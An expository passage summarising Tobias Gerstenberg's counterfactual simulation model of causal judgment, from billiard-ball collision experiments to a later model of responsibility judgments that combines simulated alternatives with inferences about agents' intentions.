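The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg uses one approach for both physical and social cases. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (2021), he and three colleagues showed people clips of colliding billiard balls. In a typical clip, ball A hits ball B, and B goes through a gate. The more certain people are that B would have missed the gate without A, the more strongly they agree that A caused it to go through. The model simulates the scene without A, adding some random variation to B's path because people can't predict it exactly. Eye movements support the idea that people do something similar, since viewers look along the path B would have taken.

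Applying the model to people requires a simulator that predicts behaviour from what a person wants and how she would pursue it, rather than from the laws of motion. In *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences* (2023), Sarah Wu, Shruti Sridhar and Gerstenberg replaced the physics with a program that plans actions, and tested it on animations in which one character helps or hinders another. In some animations, a character affects the other just by signalling what it intends to do.

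Simulating what would otherwise have happened was not enough to explain how responsible people held a character. They also considered what its actions revealed about its intentions. In effect, they asked both what the action changed, as in an intervention, and what it was evidence of, as in conditioning. For example, a lying ranger and a mistaken one can mislead Ana equally, but people will judge the liar more harshly because of what the lie reveals about him.
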